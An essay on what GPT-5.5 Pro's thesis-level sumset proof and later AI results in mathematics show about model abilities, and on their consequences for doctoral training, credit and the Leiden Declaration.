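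Shin also cannot use ChatGPT's theorem, because it requires k to be very large compared with h. That condition soon fails if k stays fixed while h grows.

Nathanson and Rajagopal define N using the integers from 0 to N, whereas Shin uses those from 0 to N − 1, so Shin's values are all one higher. For example, N(2,4) is 6 in Nathanson's convention and 7 in Shin's. The difference doesn't affect rates of growth.

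### An exact formula for four integers

Zhang determined such exact values for sets of four integers, using the interval from 0 to N as Nathanson does. The formula has two parts:

- For h from 2 to 10, N(h,4) is (h + 2)(h + 1)/2, plus 1 if h is odd.
- For h from 11 onwards, N(h,4) is (h − 3)(h − 1).

The formula gives 6 for two-fold sums, which matches the table at the start. It gives 66 for h = 10, 80 for h = 11 and 9,603 for h = 100.

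Shin had already found the smallest diameter of a four-element set with the maximum number of sums, which is the first expression, and had asked whether N(h,4) always equals it. N(h,4) stops equalling it at h = 11, where a set with exactly 17 fewer sums than the maximum begins to require the larger diameter. At h = 10, such a set needs a diameter of only 63, compared with 66 for a set with the maximum. One such set at h = 11 is {0, 7, 17, 80}.

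To prove that no shorter set works, Zhang worked out which coincidences can occur in a set that loses exactly 17 sums. For h ≥ 9, so few are possible that the diameter, after division by any common factor, must be (h − 3)(h − 1) or one of the next two integers. Short sets for all the other sizes complete the proof. The general argument covers h ≥ 17, and a complete computer search covers the smaller values.

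## What the "PhD-level" rating rests on and how far it carries

Near the start of his post, Gowers refers to "PhD-level research", but his final assessment is narrower. He puts the polynomial bound at the level of a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics thesis. He does not consider it an amazing result, because it leans very heavily on Rajagopal's ideas, but he considers it definitely a non-trivial extension of them. To find it, a doctoral student would have to spend quite some time digesting Rajagopal's paper, looking for places where it might not be optimal, and learning its algebraic techniques.

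Rajagopal writes that he would be very proud to have come up with the idea behind G and H after a week or two of pondering. He already knew the construction thoroughly, so his estimate of a week or two starts roughly where the student in Gowers's comparison would finish reading. Together the two estimates suggest a few months of a beginner's time at most, whereas a whole thesis usually has several chapters and takes years.

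The label is also only a rough guide to seniority. Rajagopal did the research that the bound depends on in a summer programme for undergraduates, and Gowers calls the resulting paper remarkable, so a very good undergraduate can evidently do better than a reasonable thesis chapter.

### A grade for the result

Gowers graded a piece of mathematics, but research involves more than producing one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, divides research into six stages: discovering questions, solving them, verifying the solutions, understanding why they work, communicating them and applying them. ChatGPT solved a problem and wrote up the solution. Nathanson had posed the question, and Rajagopal verified the proof and explained why it works. A student who writes a good thesis chapter has usually done some of each, which is why examiners can treat a thesis as evidence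 about its author.

The same inference is risky for a language model. Vatter, a mathematics professor, has spent several years trying to use models for mathematics. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter reports that they can solve some problems that people need years of study to approach, yet frequently make basic logical errors. Vatter's students show nothing like this pattern. If a model's abilities are this uneven, one thesis-quality result is weak evidence that it could choose the next problem or recognise a dead end.

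A longer project with the same model gives some direct evidence on this. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to narrow the known range of the Grothendieck constant, whose exact value has been an open problem since 1953. The constant measures how far a standard efficient method can overestimate the answer to a certain hard optimisation problem. The team ran a research system for more than five weeks in June and July 2026, with GPT-5.5 Pro doing the mathematical reasoning until GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it. The system made about 2,100 calls to these models, at an estimated cost of $5,400, and raised the lower bound from about 1.677 to 1.7135.

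The system had begun by trying to lower the upper bound instead. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six ways around one obstacle, which all failed for the same reason, and then started on a seventh. The researchers told it to try to prove that the obstacle was unavoidable, which would give a lower bound by a known theorem. After more directions like this, the system found the central argument and completed the proof. Li and colleagues conclude that it was exceptionally strong at carrying out a chosen plan and much less reliable at deciding what to try next. They issued about forty directives in all.

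Gowers's session was too short to test this kind of judgement properly, although the model stopped at a weaker bound and tried for a polynomial one only after he asked.

### Compared with the year before

The grade still marks a large change from 2025. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that GPT-5 almost certainly could not write a whole research paper, at least not a good and correct one, but could help an expert get unstuck (quoted in Willison, 2025). When it gave him wrong answers, he told it how he knew they were wrong, and after a few rounds it came up with something better.

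That was in September. The following spring Gowers received complete preprints, and neither he nor Rajagopal mentions having to correct the mathematics. The comparison is rough, because Aaronson was working on a problem in his own speciality and Gowers had looked for questions that might be easy. Both compared the model to a graduate student, but Aaronson was describing what the conversation was like and Gowers was describing the quality of the result.

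Terence Tao once compared the models to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" research assistant. The Decoder took Gowers's experience as a sign that this description might be out of date. It is out of date for the polynomial bound, but one good result doesn't show that the model is a reliable assistant.

### How original the idea was

In his section of Gowers's post, Rajagopal gives his highest praise to one step, the use of h²-dissociated sets to control relations among sums of at most h elements. He calls it quite ingenious and, as far as he can tell, completely original.

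ChatGPT combined existing ingredients in a new way. Dissociated sets come from a standard construction, and the relations that G and H imitate come from Rajagopal's geometric series. ChatGPT started from numbers u that have no short relations among them, then added the relations the proof needs by placing mu next to each u.

Described like this, the step resembles a standard method in algebra, where one defines a group by taking generators with no relations and then imposing the relations one wants. A sceptic could argue that anyone who thought of S and T as lists of relations would naturally have arrived at G and H. Rajagopal says he has good intuition for the construction in hindsight, but he had not known how to begin beforehand.

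His qualifier "as far as I can tell" matters, though, because he knows the work on sumset sizes well, but someone may have used the same device in another field under another name. It is also hard to tell whether the model found the idea or remembered it. When a human author leaves out a closely related paper, readers assume the author did not know it. The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood points out that this assumption fails for ChatGPT, which is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work.

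Wood was writing about a more famous result, an internal OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture later in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians, including Gowers, Wood and Thomas Bloom, checked and simplified the proof and added their reflections. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the proof's crucial ideas to several earlier papers in number theory. Gowers would still have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, without hesitation.

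Finding a precedent for the dissociated sets would not lower the rating by much, since recombining known methods is respectable in human mathematics too. ChatGPT's sumset proof was only a few weeks old when Gowers said that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to the unit distance result.

If recombination is normal, the useful question is how hard a given combination is to find. In the same paper, Gowers describes an informal measure of this that came out of discussions in his research group at Cambridge. An expert gets a series of hints, coded as briefly as possible, until they can reconstruct the proof. Common advice such as "look for a counterexample" might take a single bit, and surprising hints should take more. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities.

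By this measure, the polynomial bound looks fairly modest given Rajagopal's construction. He had already thought of replacing S and T with sets of small numbers. Two more hints would probably have been enough, one to keep only about half of the relations and the other to build them on numbers that are otherwise unrelated. This fits Gowers's description of a result that depends heavily on someone else's ideas but is not trivial. However, Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine mathematicians, warns that it is always tempting to declare a completed proof obvious. He had tried to disprove the unit distance conjecture and made no progress.

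### One success and an unknown number of failures

One thesis-quality result shows that GPT-5.5 Pro can produce such work, but not how often. Gowers reports success on two of Nathanson's eleven problems. The model's success rate was 100% if he tried only those two, and 18% if he tried all eleven. Neither figure would apply to open problems in general, because of how he chose the problems.

The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises several warnings Tao gave about this kind of evidence in January 2026. Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many of the easier ones have never had serious attention, so a problem may have been open for fifty years without much effort to solve it. People also rarely report failures, which makes the published successes a poor guide to how often the tools succeed.

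These warnings also apply to the sumset bound, which answers a recent and little-studied question. Tao noticed too that the more of the work an AI system does, the simpler the solution tends to be. He thought this was partly a selection effect, since autonomous systems can be run on long lists of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward answers.

He estimated at the time that AI tools could solve only one or two percent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a similar success rate from a database of attempts that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven compiled. Some later projects also report how many problems they tried. The figures in this table come from Liu, except those for GPT-6 Astra, which come from Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark.

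| Problems | System | Number tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems | Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 700 | 4 solved autonomously |
| Lemmas from eleven mathematicians' current research (First Proof, February 2026) | Internal OpenAI model | 10 | About 5 judged correct |
| The same lemmas | Aletheia | 10 | 6 accepted by most assessors |
| Erdős problems chosen for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 3% resolved |
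| Problems behind OpenAI's October 2026 release | Internal OpenAI model | About 4,000 | 372 families of results, about half unverified at release |

The rates run from under 1% to 60%. Aletheia had both the lowest and the highest rate, so the choice of problems seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. Nathanson's questions probably fall between these extremes. They were recent, like the First Proof lemmas, but nobody had needed the answers for a proof.

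None of these figures are for GPT-5.5 Pro, but Liu describes two problems on which it failed. It gave a wrong proof for a question about the rational conjugacy of cocharacters, a topic in algebraic groups, and found no solution to a question about matroids, which are combinatorial objects. Liu helped develop systems that run language models in a more organised way and picked these cases to show what the systems add, so the cases are as selective as Gowers's success.

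Both systems used ordinary GPT-5.5. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof and another checks it without seeing how the first arrived at it. Rethlas proved the statement about cocharacters correctly in 44 minutes. Danus, which coordinates a group of agents, solved the matroid problem in about five days. The model may therefore be able to solve a problem even if it fails in a single conversation. How often it succeeds also depends on how many attempts it gets and who checks them.

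A wrong proof is more worrying than a missing solution because someone has to notice the error. Wood makes this point about the unit distance result, which doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. Gowers had Rajagopal to tell him whether the preprint he received was correct, and without such a reader he could not have graded the many-fold result.

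### Game-changing ideas

Gowers qualified his conclusions. He said models had made useful contributions to his recent collaborations "without (yet) having game-changing ideas", and that he did not know how far his experience applied outside combinatorics.

The unit distance disproof challenged the first limit within weeks. When Gowers first heard about it, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of the world, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea, and a model that could produce such ideas might soon leave mathematicians little to do. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, although he did not claim that this had happened.

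Erdős's best example was a square grid, in which n points have slightly more than n pairs at the same distance. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the number of pairs can never grow like n to a fixed power above 1. The grid points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. The model replaced these with points from number systems that become more complicated as n grows, and it achieved a fixed power above 1. In the version the nine mathematicians worked out explicitly, the exponent exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

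Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why a person might have given up on this route. Choosing a different number system and keeping it fixed gives the same result as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that changing the system could help.

The mathematicians who examined the disproof disagree somewhat about how deep it is. Bloom calls it a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's construction, and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Wood believes a suitable group of experts would have found it if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent reading the model's solution, but that nobody had a reason to assemble one. Arul Shankar, by contrast, concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through.

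Less than a week later, Bloom and several colleagues used a similar argument to disprove a conjecture of Erdős about sums and products, a topic Nathanson cites as an example of a once-neglected question. The conjecture still appears to be true for ordinary integers. Rambler's *Математический ИИ помог решить задачу, которая полвека не поддавалась людям*, a Russian news report, quotes Bloom as saying that people try a little harder once they know something is possible.

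GPT-5.5 Pro also contributed to that work by suggesting one of the lemmas. Its other known results are similar. Li and colleagues obtained the new upper bound on the Grothendieck constant through conversations with GPT-5.5 Pro, before they built their larger system. The bound lowered the previous record by about 0.0003 and answered an earlier question about whether higher-dimensional constructions help. These results and the sumset bound are respectable contributions, but none contains an idea that has changed a field. Gowers's first limit therefore still looks right for the model he used, even if the unit distance result made it doubtful for AI in general.

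### Beyond combinatorics

Gowers gives the second limit because combinatorics is unusually focused on problems. One starts with a question and reasons back from it. In other areas, mathematicians more often start with a circle of ideas and see where it leads, which requires telling interesting observations from uninteresting ones. He did not know how well models would do that.

GPT-5.5 Pro contributed to work on the Grothendieck constant, which comes from analysis, and failed on the matroid question, which belongs to combinatorics. The cases are few, and each was chosen for a reason, so they don't show that the model is especially good at combinatorics.

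Stronger models have also succeeded outside combinatorics. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, found by an internal version of its next model, Astra. According to OpenAI, nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least ten years. One solution was a non-sofic group, and Gowers had gathered from talks that finding such a group was among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, observes that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. There was also a dispute about originality. Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

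These results resolve one version of Gowers's doubt, about subjects, but not the version he explained, because all ten are solutions to problems that people had already posed. Daniel Litt, an algebraic geometer and one of the nine authors, writes that many people in his area work on programmes rather than individual problems. In May he judged that AI had had minimal impact there, though he didn't expect that to last. Gowers guessed at the time that AI would soon also be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

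### Examples, search and "nose"

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Gowers (2026) returned to the question of what models can do. He called the ten results extraordinarily impressive, and said he had not necessarily expected to see one of them, on Ramsey numbers with many colours, in his lifetime. But he noticed that almost all the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples, not proofs of general statements.

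He argues that logical form cannot explain this. Vinogradov's theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is such a sum, yet nobody would call the theorem an example. In 1981 Efim Gluskin showed that in every dimension there are two geometric spaces that differ about as much as possible. His theorem has a very similar form, but everyone regards it as an example because the whole difficulty lies in producing the two spaces.

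ChatGPT's theorem is like Gluskin's in this respect. For every large k and every possible sumset size, there is a set of k small integers whose sumset has that size. The statement is general, but proving it means constructing the sets. The sumset bound is therefore in the type of mathematics where the models have had their most famous successes.

Gowers looks for the explanation in how people find examples, and lists eight ways they do it. Models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they should do well when the best approach is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. Checking well-known objects, building an object step by step, and choosing one at random or generically all seem to suit a model. Other methods require judging whether an unfinished attempt is making progress, an ability Gowers calls a "nose". It lets people ignore most possible paths, which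 matters when there are too many for even a computer to explore.

His measure of difficulty gives a rough idea of how much speed can make up for lacking a sense of which ideas are promising. A model that tries ideas sixty times as fast as a person can search about sixty times as many possibilities in the same time, which is worth only about six bits of hints, since 2⁶ is 64. That advantage is enough to find many results that people have overlooked, but not a proof that depends on a long series of surprising decisions.

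One of the methods that Gowers thinks may favour people is to leave part of an object unspecified, work out what it has to satisfy, and choose it only at the end. The proof of the polynomial bound has this structure, since it settles what the set U has to satisfy before choosing U. If ChatGPT found the proof in that order, it showed some of the judgement that Gowers had in mind. But a finished proof rarely shows how its author found it, and Rajagopal's question may have ruled out many wrong approaches in advance.

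Gowers bases his doubts partly on his own use of a later model, GPT-5.6 Pro. It often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them carefully. It also reported reducing his question to a narrower one, sometimes five times in a row without obvious progress. The seven similar attempts in the Grothendieck project seem to show the same weakness.

He gives two reasons why more training might not fix it. Published proofs leave out the thinking that led to them, so a model gets few examples of people abandoning one direction for another. And a model that can do a lot of searching has less need to learn what to skip. Li and colleagues independently suggest that the lack of such examples is a cause of the poor judgement they observed.

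The unit distance disproof provides some evidence on the other side. Shankar read the model's written reasoning, which is available for that result. The model went quickly through a vast range of ideas, as one would expect from Gowers's account, but when it reached the crucial one it homed in on the proof quite methodically. It had also spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. Shankar takes this as a sign of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a preference for constructions.

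Gowers thought the nose that models lacked might emerge within a year or two, and that they would probably overcome the difficulty quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises other coverage for portraying him as a sceptic.

Gowers said he would accept that models had acquired a nose if one of them produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem. The problem asks how large a set of points in a certain finite geometry can be without containing three in a line. The solution gave a far better bound than any before it, using a method utterly different from anything Gowers had thought of trying, and others quickly found further uses for that method.

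### The results of the autumn

Later models have produced much stronger candidates. Those models were not available in May, so their results don't affect the rating of GPT-5.5 Pro, but they do show how long the limits Gowers described lasted for AI in general.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into the 372 families of results in the table above. Liu reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen, but that many of the results would be milestones in their areas if correct. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that all of these papers contain "clever new ideas". A year earlier he had described GPT-5 as a way to get unstuck. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could build on them in many ways, which is close to what happened after the cap-set proof.

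On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, and it has consequences for the distribution of primes. Because it is a general statement rather than an example, the pattern Gowers described in August no longer holds.

It is less clear whether the proof passes his cap-set test. Alpöge worked with the model, so the answer depends partly on which of them had the main ideas. The test also requires a method that surprises experts and later seems natural to them. The proof appeared as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. A computer can check it, but people will need time to learn what is new in it.

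## What the result means for training and credit

Gowers's most practical conclusion concerns people who have not yet started. Supervisors often get a new doctoral student going with an open problem that looks fairly gentle, and Gowers thinks this has just become much harder. His argument has four steps:

1. Solving a problem that is officially open hugely encourages someone who is doing research for the first time.
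2. Papers like Nathanson's have long supplied such problems.
3. If a language model can solve the gentle ones, a supervisor can no longer use them in this way.
4. A beginner once had to prove something that nobody had proved and that at least one person found interesting. Now it has to be something that a model cannot prove.

The third step depends on models being able to solve gentle problems in general, which two successes on one list of questions did not show. That condition is easier to accept now because models have improved so much since May.

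Gowers adds that students can use models too, so they only need to prove, with a model's help, something the model could not have proved alone. But he also argues that people who have solved difficult problems themselves will be better at solving problems with AI. Beginners have not yet done this, so being able to use a model helps them less than it seems to.

The standard also keeps rising. Someone who began a PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in 2029 at the earliest, and Gowers guesses that mathematical research will have changed beyond recognition by then. A supervisor who wants a safe thesis topic therefore has to predict what models will still be unable to do in three years.

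### Rajagopal's summer in Duluth

Rajagopal's paper on sumset sizes grew out of the kind of problem Gowers has in mind. It answers two questions from one of Nathanson's earlier problem papers, and Rajagopal worked on them at the University of Minnesota Duluth's summer programme. In 2026 the programme offered nine undergraduates nine weeks of research in combinatorics, combinatorial number theory and graph theory. Two directors and several former participants, now doctoral students, guide the students, and 16 to 20 other people visit, most of them also alumni. The programme aims to show students what mathematical research is like.

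A programme like this needs problems that a student can understand within days and make progress on within two months. The sumset question was a good choice because a student can list the possible sizes for small sets by computer, notice the gaps and look for a reason. The case of three summands is also much easier than the general one, so Rajagopal would still have had a new theorem if he had proved only that case.

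Gentle problems have always made it more likely that a student will have something to publish, and models threaten that. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes an anonymous graduate student or postdoc who writes that publishing partial results is no longer possible, because someone may quickly publish a solution to the full problem.

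However, ChatGPT completed a natural sequel to Rajagopal's project, not the project itself. The sequel would have made a plausible Duluth project for 2026, and ChatGPT finished it a few weeks before that year's programme opened on 31 May. Nobody in Gowers's account tested whether the model could have found Rajagopal's theorem without his paper, so the trial is better evidence about follow-up problems than about a student's first problem.

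The case is also a reason to keep setting such problems. Without that summer's work, the model would have had no construction to improve, and Gowers would have had nobody so well prepared to suggest replacing the geometric series or to judge the result. This supports Gowers's view that solving hard problems makes people better at working with AI, although the evidence comes from only one unusually strong student.

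### Problems that a machine can already solve

Students have always learned from exercises whose answers their teachers know, so a problem could keep its training value even if a model can solve it in twenty minutes.

Another respondent quoted by Brandenberger and colleagues argues this from experience. An older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations for a more general version of an earlier paper. The calculations would not be hard for AI now, but they gave the respondent a first publication and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent advises continuing to give such problems to students even if ChatGPT can do them. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) argues more generally that students build understanding by trying, failing and reorganising their thoughts, and that they can easily mistake having seen a solution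 for having understood it.

Gowers would probably accept most of this, since he says that solving hard problems gives an insight into problem-solving that one does not get from reading other people's solutions. He would likely reply, as he has written, that solving a problem with a known answer can be very satisfying, but that this is not a sufficient reason to spend several years of one's life on mathematics.

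That answer works for a career, but less well for a first problem that takes a few months, where his point about encouragement is more relevant. A student may learn just as much from a problem that a model could have solved, but will probably not feel as proud of solving it. Gowers goes too far when he says that giving a student a gentle problem "is no longer an option". Supervisors can still do it, but the problem is then an exercise and may not count as a contribution.

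Chess players still study positions that a computer can solve at once, and Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that chess is thriving. The comparison supports keeping the exercises, but it does not help a student who needs publications to get a job, because publishing in a mathematics journal depends on having a new result, whereas winning a chess tournament depends on beating other people.

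There is also the practical difficulty that someone else may put the problem into a model first. One respondent's research group had decided to work on some problems with little use of AI and presented its unfinished work to a visiting graduate student. The visitor later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof for one of the problems.

Experiences like this could reduce the supply of gentle problems. Several respondents say they have become reluctant to share their work, and one thinks it is no longer safe to put open problems or future directions in a paper. Anyone can now give a model the eleven questions in Nathanson's paper, or the open questions at the end of *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*, which include what happens in finite groups and whether the main theorem holds for four summands when there are at least five integers.

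Even if students get publishable results, it becomes harder to tell what they have learned. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, worries that students could use AI to get such results without learning to solve problems, according to The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) writes that mathematicians have several goals, such as finding new theorems, understanding mathematics and teaching people to think, and have long used some of these as proxies for others. A thesis full of new theorems was good evidence that a student understood the mathematics and had learned to think, as long as nobody could produce the theorems without doing both.

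### What programmes have done so far

The clearest changes are rules about when students may use AI. MIT PRIMES, a programme in which school students do research with a mentor, sets out its rules in *AI Use in Student Mathematical Research*. Students may use AI to find papers, explain definitions or help them follow a published proof. They need their mentor's permission before using it to suggest conjectures or outline a proof, and they may not use it at all on exercises their mentor has set. They must also keep a log of their prompts and leave out any AI-generated proof they cannot verify themselves.

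Under these rules, a mentor can set a problem that a model could solve, and the student still has to solve it. Gowers thinks supervisors can no longer rely on problems of this kind. This approach is easier in a school programme than in a PhD, because school students are not competing for academic jobs.

The guide also links to *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026), an MIT professor's advice for older students, written in the same month as Gowers's post. Etingof proposes that mathematicians use AI "in order to know more mathematics". By this standard, a student who gets a theorem from a model without understanding it has gained little.

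Some summer programmes have made AI part of the research. The theme in Emory University's *Call for Summer 2026 Applications* was "Computational Science and AI for New Mathematics". One project explored how agents based on language models could take part in algebra and number theory research, from computer experiments to formal verification. This is close to the collaboration that Gowers recommends, but Emory had planned it by January, so it was not a response to him. The Duluth programme also closed its applications in February. Summer 2027 will be the first that either programme could plan with his argument in mind.

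Doctoral training seems to have changed more through individual supervisors than through new rules. One student says an adviser expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less time to learn things slowly. Another has noticed professors referring students to AI when the students had asked for a person's help. A third describes a department whose members are angry in private but have not committed to anything. These accounts are anonymous and may not be typical. If they are typical, many students are collaborating with models in the way Gowers describes, but without the training he thinks makes it work.

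### Credit and motive

Gowers sometimes gets emails from people who want to do mathematical research but aren't sure it still makes sense. He warns them that if their goal is to have their name forever attached to a theorem or definition, it may soon be out of reach for everybody.

Gowers supports this with a thought experiment in which a mathematician solves a major problem through a long exchange with a language model. The mathematician plays a useful guiding role, but the model does all the technical work and produces the main ideas. He does not think we would regard this as a major achievement of the mathematician.

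The example assumes that it is clear who had the main ideas. This is not entirely clear for the sumset bound, because Rajagopal's question may have sent the model in the right direction. One of the early-career mathematicians finds it hard to say whether some ideas come from the AI or from their own thinking, prompted by the discussion with it. If such cases become common, mathematicians may argue more about credit before they stop caring about it.

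A dispute in September 2026 shows how much people still care about credit. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of pressuring him not to credit a collaborator who works for Anthropic. Buckmaster also said that OpenAI had built on their unpublished work on a famous problem about fluid flow. OpenAI denies using this work, according to Aaj Tak's Hindi news report *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*.

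For people who can do without fame, Gowers sees the skill they gain as the main reason to struggle with hard problems. He compares them to good programmers, who get better code from a model, and to people with a solid grasp of arithmetic, who notice when a calculator's answer feels wrong. He adds that mathematical skill transfers well to other work.

The first part of this reason holds only while models benefit from a skilled partner. In his July 2026 post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers expects them to overtake people in every part of mathematics eventually. He writes that this might happen within two or three years, or that people might be lucky and have quite a bit longer. A student who started in 2026 could finish just as the skill stops being useful for research.

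### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which prompted this post, came out of a workshop in Leiden that Gowers attended in September 2025. It appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 3,000 people had signed it by the time Gowers wrote.

It begins with values that its authors want to preserve. Proofs should give certainty and explain why a result is true, and anyone should be able to check them without proprietary tools. Every result should have specific authors, who take the credit and answer for mistakes. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards and choose for themselves what to study.

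The authors describe how AI could undermine these values. Models can produce convincing but wrong proofs and often fail to cite the work they draw on. Companies announce results in press releases, and researchers may begin to choose questions because a machine can handle them. The recommendations include keeping credit and responsibility with people, publishing in peer-reviewed venues and not training models on an author's work without consent.

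Gowers agrees with almost all of the declaration's eleven recommendations for individual mathematicians, but he did not sign it because he is unsure about several things it states with confidence. His main doubt is about ownership. If an AI system read the literature, solved many of the problems it found and formalised its own proofs, no human would have anything to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers asks whether that alone would make the results undesirable. He points out that most stars are not named after anyone, and that mathematicians might get used to the same being true of theorems.

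Gowers would be sad to lose the pleasure of working on a problem for months, which has sustained him for forty years. But he finds it hard to argue that everyone should do mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of the world's population enjoys it. GPT-5.6 Pro solved two problems that he had thought hard about with much younger collaborators, each from a single prompt. He found this strange and not particularly pleasant, though he was glad to see the problems solved.

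Gowers worries most about what would happen if people stopped training. If a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else, the literature would survive, but reviving the subject from it would take decades. AI could have a similar effect if it left nobody willing to spend years becoming an expert. Daniel Litt described such a future in a talk called "The End of Mathematics". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise could be lost completely. He thinks this is unlikely, but that mathematicians must act to prevent it.

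Gowers's remedy is to change what earns credit. Suppose one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. He thinks the second should get most of the credit. That credit would be more like the gratitude people feel towards someone who wrote a beautiful textbook than like admiration for talent or speed.

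This would give beginners a way to contribute that does not depend on proving something a model can't. Gowers himself raises the objection that a future model might write the ideal textbook for each reader. A survey respondent finds it hard to imagine anyone paying for this kind of explanation on a large scale, and says that the people promoting it mostly have permanent jobs already. The second objection is more pressing, because students need a salary now. Gratitude would help them only if hiring committees and funders treated it as they now treat a new theorem.

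Other mathematicians share the emphasis on understanding but are less willing to give up ownership. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explains why he helped write the declaration and calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics. Mint reports that 25 leading mathematicians made the same point in an open letter in September 2026. They call solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that rushed announcements will disrupt how mathematicians pass ideas on to each other. They also complain that AI results raise serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. Gowers agrees that people should properly credit ideas that a model may have used, but expects this to matter less in the long run.

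### What early-career mathematicians report

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, all at MIT, started their survey because the best-known voices in this debate have secure jobs. Between 17 September and 8 October 2026, they collected answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Aaj Tak reports some of the percentages:

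| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Less likely than a couple of months earlier to stay in academic mathematics | 69.9% |
| More likely to stay | 9% |
| Expect AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job | 76.3% |
| Less motivated to do research because of AI | 76.5% |
| Worried about whether mathematics will still be rewarding in ten years | 59% |

The survey is also relevant to Gowers's suggestion that students can work with models. Of the 181 respondents who said how they pay for a subscription, 62% use their own money. Only 23% mentioned access through their department or university. Gowers, who had been given access to GPT-5.5 Pro, agrees that it is a real problem if some researchers cannot use good models.

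The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* notes that the first figure in the table measures a change in people's own estimates of their chance of staying. It does not mean that 70% plan to leave, because someone whose estimate fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone whose estimate fell from 50% to 5%.

The respondents also may not represent their generation well. The survey spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. The most worried people may have been the most likely to reply. The researchers warn that the survey is not rigorous data collection and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and whom they contacted. AI is probably not the only cause of the pessimism, since one respondent describes the job market as depressing even without considering AI.

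Almost everyone answered the survey before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports a different mood a few weeks before the survey opened, among more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Many of them were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. That group was small and included people with permanent posts, so the difference does not show that opinion changed over those weeks.

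Neither source directly tests Gowers's argument. The survey reached people who had already begun research, but he was writing about those who have yet to find a first problem. The number of applicants to doctoral programmes and the time new students take to prove their first result would be better evidence.
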